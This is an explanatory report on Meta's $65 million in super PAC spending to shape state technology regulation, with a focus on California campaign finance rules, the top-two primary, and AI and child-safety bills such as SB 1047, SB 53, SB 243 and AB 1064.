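# Meta's California super PAC and the fight over state technology regulation

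## Super PACs and California state elections: the background

In February 2026, Politico reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had put $65 million into two political committees to help elect state politicians friendly to AI and the technology industry. One committee, with $20 million, works only in California, Meta's home state. Meta presented the effort as a response to many burdensome AI bills from state governments, according to the opening of Politico's report, reproduced in AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*.

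When the news broke, California lawmakers were considering more than 50 bills to regulate AI, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). With Congress gridlocked and President Trump hostile to AI regulation, California was one place where such rules had a real chance of passing. The sum was also large for state politics. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that outside groups spent a total of $74.2 million on California's legislative races in 2022, the last election year without a presidential race. Meta alone had now set aside more than a quarter of that amount for California.

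### Contribution limits and independent expenditures

California limits how much a donor may give to a candidate. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's campaign finance law, lists the current limits in *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*. In 2025 and 2026, a candidate for the Legislature may accept up to $5,900 per election from any one person, company or committee. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor may give a candidate up to $11,800 across the two. A company cannot give more by using subsidiaries, because the state adds together contributions from affiliated entities. Candidates for governor may accept up to $39,200 per election from any one donor. Political parties may give legislative candidates unlimited amounts, but a donor may give no more than $49,000 a year to the party account that funds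 those contributions.

These limits don't apply to independent expenditures, which are sums spent for or against a candidate, typically on television advertisements or mailed flyers, without coordinating with any candidate's campaign. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited amounts in this way. The term comes from federal politics, and the FPPC's chart of limits doesn't list super PACs, but its rules have the same effect. A committee that passes money on to state candidates may take only $9,800 a year from one donor for that purpose, while a committee that gives nothing to candidates' campaigns may take any amount. To match a $20 million deposit, a campaign would need about 3,400 donors giving the $5,900 maximum.

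The legal distinction between contributions and independent spending goes back to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions but struck down limits on independent spending as restrictions on political expression, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Buckley v. Valeo*. In 2010, the Court's *Citizens United* ruling let corporations pay for independent expenditures from their own treasuries. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance* (2015) describes these expenditures as protected speech regardless of the speaker. Two months after the ruling, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not limit donations to a group that makes only independent expenditures, according to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

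These rulings rest on the view that a contribution to a candidate can be corrupt because it can be given in exchange for a favor, while money spent without consulting the candidate is more like the spender's own speech. Judges have been unwilling to limit that spending.

The framework changed little in 2026. In June the Supreme Court removed a federal limit on political parties, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted that the ruling applies only to parties and that super PACs still may not coordinate with federal candidates. A more direct challenge comes from Maine, where voters in 2024 capped donations to super PACs at $5,000. A federal judge blocked the cap in July 2025, and an appeals court in Boston heard arguments over it on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026). The case matters outside Maine because the Supreme Court has never decided whether a legislature may limit such donations.

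Outside spending on California's legislative races rose from $74.2 million in 2022 to nearly $100 million in 2024, and it had passed $128 million by October 29, 2026, according to Johnson and Kimelman.

### The rule against coordination

All of this applies only if the spending is actually independent. If a committee and a candidate plan an advertisement together, California treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, so the $5,900 limit applies.

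The state's test for coordination, described in the FPPC's *Made at the Behest; Independent versus Coordinated Expenditures*, is broad as written. An advertisement counts as coordinated if the committee pays for it at the candidate's request or suggestion, or after the two sides have discussed its content, timing, audience or placement. In some situations, the FPPC presumes coordination unless the committee proves otherwise. These include when a committee acts on polling or plans it got from the campaign, hires a consultant who is also advising the candidate on strategy in the same race, reuses the campaign's video footage, or is run by one of the candidate's former senior aides from the current campaign.

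Several activities do not count as coordination. A committee may interview a candidate about issues that affect the committee. It may get a photograph, a biography and a position paper from the campaign, and it may tell the candidate about an expenditure after making it. An earlier contribution does not count as coordination either, so a company can legally give a candidate $5,900 and then spend millions on the same race. Committees that work across many races may also share information and remain independent of each other, which is useful when several of them support the same candidate.

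In effect, the rule bans joint planning, but a candidate can still know who paid for the help, and a committee can still find out beforehand where the candidate stands on a bill.

### The top-two primary

California uses a top-two primary, which voters adopted in 2010, for state offices such as governor and legislator. All candidates appear on one ballot in the first round, and the two with the most votes advance to the general election, even if they belong to the same party. In 2026 the first round fell on June 2 and the general election on November 3.

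A top-two primary can produce two finalists from one party. Suppose 65 percent of a district's voters choose a Democrat and 35 percent a Republican. If two Democrats win 35 and 30 percent, and two Republicans win 20 and 15, both Democrats advance to November. If only one Republican runs and wins the full 35 percent, the weaker Democrat is eliminated in June. The finalists therefore depend on how many candidates each party fields as well as on how the district leans, and a crowded field can hurt any candidate. In state Senate District 4, where registered Republicans outnumber Democrats, a split Republican vote helped eliminate the sitting Republican senator in the first round, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026).

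Several California contests in 2026 were between two Democrats. Scott Wiener and Connie Chan advanced with 40 and 30 percent of the vote for Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco seat in Congress, and two Democrats advanced in the statewide race for insurance commissioner. In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, Jackie Elward, a city council member with union support, faced a fellow Democrat, a Marin County supervisor, in November, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026).

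In a district where no Republican can win, a company that wants a friendlier lawmaker can support the Democrat it prefers. Under California's top-two primary, it can spend in June to keep a rival off the November ballot, or wait until November, when Republicans and independents have to choose between two Democrats and can't use party labels to decide. Political analysts told KQED that tech-funded super PACs had most of their successes with Democrats in safe districts.

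The primary in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, illustrates the scale of outside spending. The leading Democrats competing for a place in the top two were Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the California Democratic Party, and Mark Pulido, a city councilmember. Between April 9 and June 2, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). That is almost twelve times the $784,000 voluntary ceiling the state sets on a candidate's own spending in an Assembly primary. Candidates who accept the ceiling can buy space for a statement in the sample ballot.

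### How a bill becomes law, and who can stop it

The Legislature has two houses, an Assembly with 80 members and a Senate with 40. All the Assembly seats and half of the Senate seats were on the ballot in 2026. A member of either house can introduce a bill. Committees hear it and may amend it or let it die. If they approve it, the full house votes, and if it passes, the other house repeats the process. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all seats, which is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate.

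Democrats went into the 2026 elections with a supermajority of more than two-thirds in both houses, including 30 of the 40 Senate seats. After the June primary, Greenberg Traurig rated only three Democratic seats in each house as vulnerable, while 14 Republican seats across the two houses looked open to a Democratic challenge. Control of the Legislature was not expected to change hands.

Democrats mostly decide whether a technology bill passes, since they can pass one without any Republican votes. They hold 30 seats in the Senate, where a bill needs 21 votes, so it fails if ten Democrats and all the Republicans withhold their votes. An industry that wants to block regulation therefore needs only a fairly small group of sympathetic Democrats, not a Republican majority, and the top-two primary offers a way to elect them in safe districts.

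The governor is the other obstacle. A supermajority of legislators can override a veto, but California's very rarely do, so a veto usually stops a bill until the next attempt. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat in office since 2019, made the final decision on the bills of 2025 and 2026. He must leave office at the turn of the year because California limits governors to two terms. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, and Steve Hilton, a Republican commentator endorsed by Trump, advanced to the November election with 28 and 25 percent of the primary vote, respectively. Technology companies therefore faced a new governor as well as new legislators.

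The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and the relevant one began in December 2024. A bill that stalled in 2025 could come back in 2026, but with few exceptions it had to pass both houses by August 31, 2026. Newsom then had until September 30 to act on it. Bills that missed the August deadline died with the session, and lawmakers who still want them must reintroduce them in the session that opens in December 2026.

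New members elected in November 2026 took office too late to vote on that year's bills. If Meta's campaign spending affected those bills at all, it did so through lawmakers already in office, some of whom had another election ahead. Its effect on who sits in the Legislature can only show up in votes from the next session onward.

### Timeline

- **July 2025:** Meta transfers $20 million to its new committee for state races in California, according to CalMatters.
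- **August 2025:** Meta gives $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties.
- **September 23, 2025:** Meta's American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), a committee for state races in several states, becomes public, as reported by Bellan (2025), in *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*.
- **Late September 2025:** Meta transfers $45 million to ATEP, according to Harikrishnan A (2026), in *Meta Pours $65 Million Into Super PACs to Influence California’s Tech Policy*.
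- **February 2, 2026:** Politico reports the $65 million total.
- **April 9, 2026:** The wave of outside spending in the Assembly District 67 primary begins.
- **June 2, 2026:** California holds its top-two primary.
- **August 31, 2026:** The Legislature reaches its deadline for passing bills.
- **September 30, 2026:** Newsom reaches the deadline for signing or vetoing them.
- **November 3, 2026:** California holds its general election.

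## The $65 million: Meta's committees, their money and who controls them

Meta put the $65 million that Politico reported in February 2026 into two committees in the summer and fall of 2025. By the end of that year the committees had spent about one percent of it, and in the summer of 2026 they returned $25 million to Meta. The $65 million equals a little under three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which CalMatters puts at $201 billion.

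### The Meta California committee

Meta announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California in August 2025 and gave it $20 million. CalMatters reported that the transfer took place in July, before the announcement. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, leads the committee and directs its spending.

The committee's awkward name is probably due to a California law that requires a "sponsored" committee to include its sponsor's name in its own. A committee is sponsored when one organization supplies at least 80 percent of its funds. Meta chose a phrase whose initials spell the company's name and added the name in brackets. The names of Meta's three other committees for state races don't include the company's name.

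Meta told CalMatters that the committee's purpose was to help elect state candidates in California, "no matter their party affiliation," who "support and defend the American tech industry." That purpose extends beyond legislative races. Harikrishnan A noted that in February 2026 the committee had not ruled out entering the race for governor, and it later spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra.

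Filings with the California Secretary of State show that the committee still had about $19.7 million at the start of 2026, so it had used only about $300,000 in its first months.

### The American Technology Excellence Project

ATEP became public on September 23, 2025, about four weeks after the California committee. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland said the company was investing "tens of millions" in it, according to Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*. The sum was $45 million, which Meta transferred in late September.

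Outside consultants run ATEP. Brian Baker, a longtime Republican strategist, leads it and works with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. The pairing suits a committee that wants allies in both parties, because both Democratic and Republican state legislatures regulate technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Baker before the 2024 election to strengthen his relationships with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report that Quartz cites.

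ATEP's stated aims go a little beyond AI. *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* (Bowden, 2025) lists them as defending American technology companies, promoting progress in AI and keeping parents in charge of how their children use AI apps. Baker said the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries."

Harikrishnan A reports that ATEP had spent just over $329,000 by the end of 2025, mainly on polling, consultants and lawyers. That spending fits a committee still choosing its races. Meta had not said publicly which states it would target.

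### Reporting to the tax authority

Meta classes all of its committees for state races as Section 527 organizations, named after the section of the US tax code that covers political organizations. They pay no income tax on the money they raise and spend for elections. In exchange, they must disclose their donors and spending. The Meta California committee files with the state. ATEP, a nonfederal committee outside the Federal Election Commission's system, reported Meta's $45 million to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

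The difference affects how soon the public learns of a donation. An organization that reports to the IRS must name anyone who gives it $200 or more in a year and anyone it pays $500 or more. In an odd-numbered year, it has to file only twice, at the end of July and at the end of January. Money that reached ATEP in late September 2025 could therefore stay undisclosed until the end of January 2026. Politico published the total on February 2.

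Even then, the contribution did not immediately appear in the IRS's online database. Meta attributed this to technical problems and said it was submitting paper filings. Politico worked from copies of IRS filings it had obtained.

California requires faster and more detailed reports than the IRS does. In the 90 days before an election, a committee that makes an independent expenditure of $1,000 or more on a state race must report it within 24 hours and name the candidate. The IRS form lists who received a payment and its purpose, but it has no field for the candidate who benefited. To trace ATEP's spending to particular races, a researcher has to go through the reports filed in each state.

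### One committee for each party

In February 2026 Meta added two committees. The Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. Meta has not explained the split, but the likely reason is that primary voters may distrust an advertisement from a group that also helps the other party. With two committees, Meta can advertise in both parties' primaries under different names.

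Meta was slow to list the new committees in its policy on political giving. In May 2026 it named only two "newly formed" organizations there, the California committee and ATEP, but by August it named all four. Meta had also changed its statement that it "plans to support" state candidates through these organizations to say that it "supports" those candidates.

The new committees do not seem to have raised the total. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, describes Meta's giving as spread across four super PACs. Yet the $20 million for the California committee and the $45 million for ATEP already add up to $65 million. If the total covers all four, the two partisan committees must have drawn on money that Meta had deposited earlier, probably in ATEP, since the California committee exists only for races in California.

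### What the headline figure covers

Several reports presented the $65 million as money for California. The opening of Politico's article, as AllSides reproduces it, refers to candidates whom Meta views "as supportive of the AI and tech industry in California." A reader could easily conclude that all the candidates were Californian, although the next sentence mentions bills from "state governments." Harikrishnan A explicitly describes the full amount as an expansion of Meta's political footprint in California, but also notes that ATEP can work in several states.

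Only the $20 million, or 31 percent of the total, was reserved for California. ATEP could have spent there too, but as of spring 2026 it had no committee in the state and was active elsewhere. During the primaries, Meta's committees backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI legislation or a moratorium on new data centers, according to Anastasakos.

The $65 million figure also omits much of Meta's political spending in its home state. It excludes the $5 million that Meta gave in 2025 to California Leads, a separate committee it funds with Google, which went on to spend $17 million on legislative races, by Wolffe's count. It also excludes lobbying, direct contributions to candidates and parties, and donations to charities at the request of officials. Yet the figure is too high for the two committees it describes, for which $20 million is a better starting point.

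### The refunds

In February 2026, Meta said it might give the committees more money later in the year. The next large transfers on record were refunds to Meta. ATEP returned $22 million in two payments, in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. The New York Times reported the refunds on October 16, and Anastasakos summarized its findings the next day.

| Committee | Received from Meta in 2025 | Spent by the end of 2025 | Refunded in July and August 2026 | Received minus refunds |
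|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta California committee | $20 million | about $0.3 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| ATEP | $45 million | about $0.3 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| Total | $65 million | about $0.6 million | $25 million | $40 million |

The last column shows the upper limit on what the committees could spend from Meta's original deposits, not what they spent. For ATEP, the limit also covers whatever it passed on to the two partisan committees.

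ATEP gave back almost half of its money, while the California committee gave back 15 percent. As a result, California, Meta's home state, accounted for about 43 percent of the remaining money in the fall, up from 31 percent at the start.

Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to say more. By August, California and many other states had held their primaries, and the fall campaign had not fully begun. Meta would have had little reason to withdraw the money then if it expected to need it for November. It may have found fewer races worth entering than it had planned for, or decided that its money was becoming a liability for the candidates it helped. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also held back, reportedly canceling a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a national pro-AI group.

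Meta paid the $65 million and the committees later refunded part of it, though some accounts describe the money as a pledge that Meta partly withdrew. Refunds are easy when a committee has a single donor, because nobody else has a claim on the balance or a say in how it is used. The refunded money went back into Meta's general funds, which the company could use for anything, including other political committees.

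### What Meta says it wants

Meta's public case is about AI. In its policy on political engagement, the company says it is investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI and wants "pro-innovation regulation." It does not say there which rules it would consider pro-innovation.

The policy gives the committees a wider purpose than the launch announcements did. Meta writes that they support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities," and AI is only one of the subjects on which it sets out its positions. The others include:

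- **Privacy:** Meta supports rules that protect consumers but still let them use its products "in a consistent manner."
- **Young users:** It wants app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's approval before a child can download an app.
- **Liability for content:** It wants to preserve Section 230, the federal law that largely shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.
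- **Competition:** It describes its market as fiercely competitive and favors policies that keep its services available.
- **Economic growth:** It wants policies that support its business and its customers.

Between May and August 2026, Meta expanded its position on economic growth to call for policies "to build and maintain the physical infrastructure" behind its services, which in practice means mainly data centers. During those months, its committees were active in states that were debating limits on data centers. The committees could therefore spend for or against a candidate who had taken no position on AI models.

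Meta's rules for choosing state candidates are loose. Its stated goal is to elect candidates whose policies help people form communities and connect with one another, which is close to its corporate mission statement and broad enough to include almost any candidate. For federal races, Meta has a separate committee, Meta PAC, which it founded in 2011 because US law bars corporations from giving to federal candidates. It lists five kinds of factor that guide this committee, including a candidate's general agreement with Meta, the company's presence in the district, political balance, and the interests of employees and shareholders. It publishes no such list for state races, where it can use its own funds.

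Under Meta's policy on political contributions, its Head of Global Policy oversees all corporate political activity, sometimes with help from policy, communications and legal staff. Political payments go through the same approval process as any other company expense. A committee of independent board members oversees the policy, but the published text doesn't require it to approve individual payments. Twice a year, Meta publishes a list of its contributions to state candidates and Section 527 organizations.

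Meta also says that the personal political preferences of its executives, directors and employees do not influence its contributions, and that it makes no campaign contribution expecting something in return. The second commitment matches the legal distinction between a contribution and a bribe. It still allows Meta to support candidates because they already agree with the company, which is the committees' declared purpose.

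### A super PAC with one owner

Large consumer companies have rarely set up their own super PACs, although *Citizens United* allows it. They more often give through trade associations or committees with many donors, which spread the cost and keep a single brand from becoming the issue in a race.

In September 2025, The Verge examined what was new about Meta's approach in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*. Parts of it had precedents in the 2024 election, when the cryptocurrency industry set up several super PACs to replace hostile officials with allies, and Elon Musk spent more than $235 million through his own super PACs to help Republicans. But the cryptocurrency committees served an industry, and Musk used his personal fortune. Meta is spending the money of a public company, whose shares millions of people own directly or through their pension funds.

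In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's majority considered the objection that a corporation might spend money on politics against its shareholders' wishes. It answered that shareholders could correct abuses "through the procedures of corporate democracy." They can, for example, vote out directors or sell their shares.

Shareholder votes offer little protection at Meta because Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of them. He owns roughly one share in seven, but his class of stock carries ten votes per share, while ordinary shares carry one. He can therefore elect the board, including the independent directors who oversee the policy on contributions, and defeat any shareholder proposal on political spending even if every other shareholder supports it. For this reason, FeedBagel's *Meta Creates California Super PAC to Influence AI Industry Politics* quotes the judgment that Zuckerberg "has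 essentially created his own personal California super PAC."

That is accurate about ultimate authority but slightly overstates Zuckerberg's role in daily business. Rice and Baker run the committees, and there is no public evidence that he picks the candidates. But if he wanted the spending to stop or serve a different end, no other shareholder or group of shareholders could outvote him. Meta's promise that executives' personal preferences play no part therefore depends on his restraint.

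The claim about AI rivals also rests on the committee having a single donor. An industry committee has to pursue aims that its donors share, whereas a committee with one donor can favor rules that suit that donor and burden its competitors. Technology laws provide many opportunities to do this, because their effects depend heavily on which companies they cover and who has to do the work of compliance.

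Meta's officials describe the aim differently. Rice argued on behalf of the whole industry, warning that Sacramento's regulatory environment could "stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger California's lead in technology. If Meta's committees help defeat a general AI safety bill, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also avoid its costs, whether or not they wanted the bill to fail. Meta also shares a California committee with Google, one of its main competitors in AI. The Verge's article appeared before Meta's committees had spent any significant sum, so its title was a prediction about how the company would use them.

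Meta's interests conflict most clearly with its competitors' over its request that lawmakers make app stores check ages and obtain parents' consent, rather than over AI models. That duty would fall mainly on Apple and Google, which run the two dominant stores. It would help Meta with a problem the company would otherwise have to solve in its own apps. ATEP's promise to keep parents in charge fits Meta's position well.

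## California's technology laws before 2026 and the attempts to override them from Washington

When Meta announced its California committee in August 2025, most of the state's rules for AI companies were still bills. California had a broad privacy law from 2018, and in 2024 Newsom had signed several narrower measures. AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data from January 2026. SB 976 barred social media companies from showing minors feeds built on their past behavior unless a parent agreed. No California law yet dealt with the risk that a very capable model could cause a catastrophe, or with chatbots that act as companions. By mid-October 2025 Newsom had signed a law on each subject and vetoed a stricter bill on each.

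### SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applied to any developer that did business in California, even one based elsewhere. Before training such a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. It then had to take reasonable care that the model would not cause "critical harm," such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

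Meta opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time. The company had a particular reason to object because it let anyone download and modify its Llama models. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty after developers of open models complained, but the duty of care still covered modified versions of a model. Meta's objection was about future models, since the largest Llama model of 2024 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

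The Legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of large models but exempt small, specialized models that could be just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. But he rejected the view that California should not act, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act.

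Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. SB 53, also by Wiener, adopted key parts of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 requires any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model it releases. Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These larger companies must also send the state regular summaries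 of the risks from models they use only internally.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
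| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

The main thing SB 53 dropped from SB 1047 was the duty to prevent harm. Under SB 53, a company decides how much risk to accept and breaks the law only if it hides that decision or departs from it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. The maximum penalty also shrank, to less than three minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model trained with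 $100 million of computing power, and the figure would have grown with the cost of later models.

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold but changes the burden on companies above it, so Newsom's objection to judging models by size cannot fully explain his change of mind. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework."

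Meta's revenue is about 400 times the limit for the fuller set of duties, so the law applies to it in full once it starts training a model above the computing threshold. The company lobbied against SB 53 but called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Compliance was unlikely to be much of a burden, since Meta had already published its own safety framework in February 2025. It may have worried more about further legislation. The law's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that smaller developers' models may also become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed."

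### Companion chatbots and children

On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another. Meta, which offers AI characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, had a direct interest in both. In August, Reuters had reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

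SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Meta's AI characters fit the definition, and its general assistant may too, depending on how a court reads "capable of meeting a user's social needs."

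According to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), a company that offers such a chatbot must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
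- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. For a company with as many users as Meta, the total could far exceed SB 53's penalties. But the duties toward minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, so a child who gives a false birth date may not get the reminders.

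The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*. Newsom said chatbots could educate and connect people but, without guardrails, could also exploit and endanger children.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have let companies offer companion chatbots to minors only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that an earlier version would also have banned social scoring and some facial recognition for children.

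SB 243 requires companies to take certain steps, while AB 1064 would have judged them by what their chatbots might do. That standard is hard to meet because developers can reduce a language model's unwanted answers but can't rule them out. Meta would have had to show that no foreseeable conversation with a teenager could go wrong in the listed ways, or keep minors away from its AI characters altogether.

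Meta's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), led a coalition against the bill. Its letter to Newsom, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but called its definitions vague and its standards for what a company should know unreasonable. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying its restrictions were so broad that they could end up banning minors from these products entirely. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether."

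In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by large technology companies. The companies did lobby hard and got the result they wanted, but that doesn't show that Newsom would otherwise have signed the bill. His argument about a ban was a reasonable reading of it, and the group had lost a bill it had helped to write.

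The Legislature did not override Newsom's veto, although 59 Assembly members had voted for the bill, five more than an override needs in that house, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*. The Assembly dropped the vetoed bill from its agenda in January 2026, and Newsom signed stricter chatbot rules that September.

### Age signals and warning labels

Two other laws that Newsom signed in October 2025 apply directly to social media. AB 1043 is meant to help companies know which users are children. From January 2027, companies that make operating systems or run app stores must ask for a user's age or birth date when an account is set up, then pass an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, to the apps that the person uses.

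Meta supported AB 1043, even though the law left out the parental approval for downloads that Meta had asked for. The law treats a developer as knowing a user's age bracket once its app receives the signal, so Meta will find it harder to argue that it didn't know a user was a minor. The same rule makes SB 243's duties toward minors easier to enforce. Newsom signed the bill but asked lawmakers to amend it before it took effect, partly because families often share an account or a device.

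AB 56, also by Bauer-Kahan, requires social media platforms such as Instagram to show minors a health warning from January 2027. The warning appears when the user first opens the app each day. After three hours of use, it returns as an unskippable warning lasting at least 30 seconds, and then repeats every hour. Technology groups objected that forcing companies to criticize their own products violates free speech. Newsom approved the bill as part of the same child safety package.

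### Automated decisions

SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or guides decisions such as hiring and firing. It would also have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone. The bill mattered to Meta as a large employer rather than as a maker of AI models. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

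Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He agreed that automated decision systems could harm workers, but said the bill would require businesses to give notice when using even harmless tools and did not focus on specific misuse. He also pointed to regulations that state agencies had already written on automated decisions.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 771, which was closer to Meta's main business. It would have let courts fine large social media platforms up to $1 million for each intentional violation if their algorithms helped someone break California's civil rights laws, for example by spreading threats against a minority group. Newsom called the bill premature and said the state should first find out whether existing civil rights law covered such cases.

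Governor Newsom vetoed some technology bills for reasons other than protecting the industry. SB 274 would have limited how long public agencies could keep data from automated license plate readers. According to his message in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he rejected it because of its cost and because police might need older data to solve crimes. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in fall 2025.

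Still, among the bills that mattered most to AI companies, he signed those that required them to disclose information or add warnings and safeguards, and vetoed those that would have held them responsible for what their systems might do. Companies could therefore lose a vote in the Legislature and still avoid the strictest rules. They could not count on the next governor to veto such bills, which made the 2026 elections more important to them.

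### Congress and the executive order

Technology companies had first looked for protection in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep it. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

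Meta announced its California committee in August, the month after the vote. The timing fits Meta's stated reasons, though it doesn't prove that the vote prompted the decision. If Congress would not override state laws, a company that disliked them had to influence the states one at a time.

Republican leaders in Congress tried again in November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and on December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president can't repeal a state law, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

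The task force began work in January 2026, but it can't suspend a law by itself. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department identifies a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court has to agree to block it. The government's arguments are untested. One is that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, which affected farmers across the country.

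Colorado was the first target. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by automated systems, and it was the only state law that Trump's order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the act by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law in May. The lawsuit may have contributed, although lawmakers had already postponed the act once because of their own doubts. Because the change came before any court had ruled, the government got no decision it could use against California.

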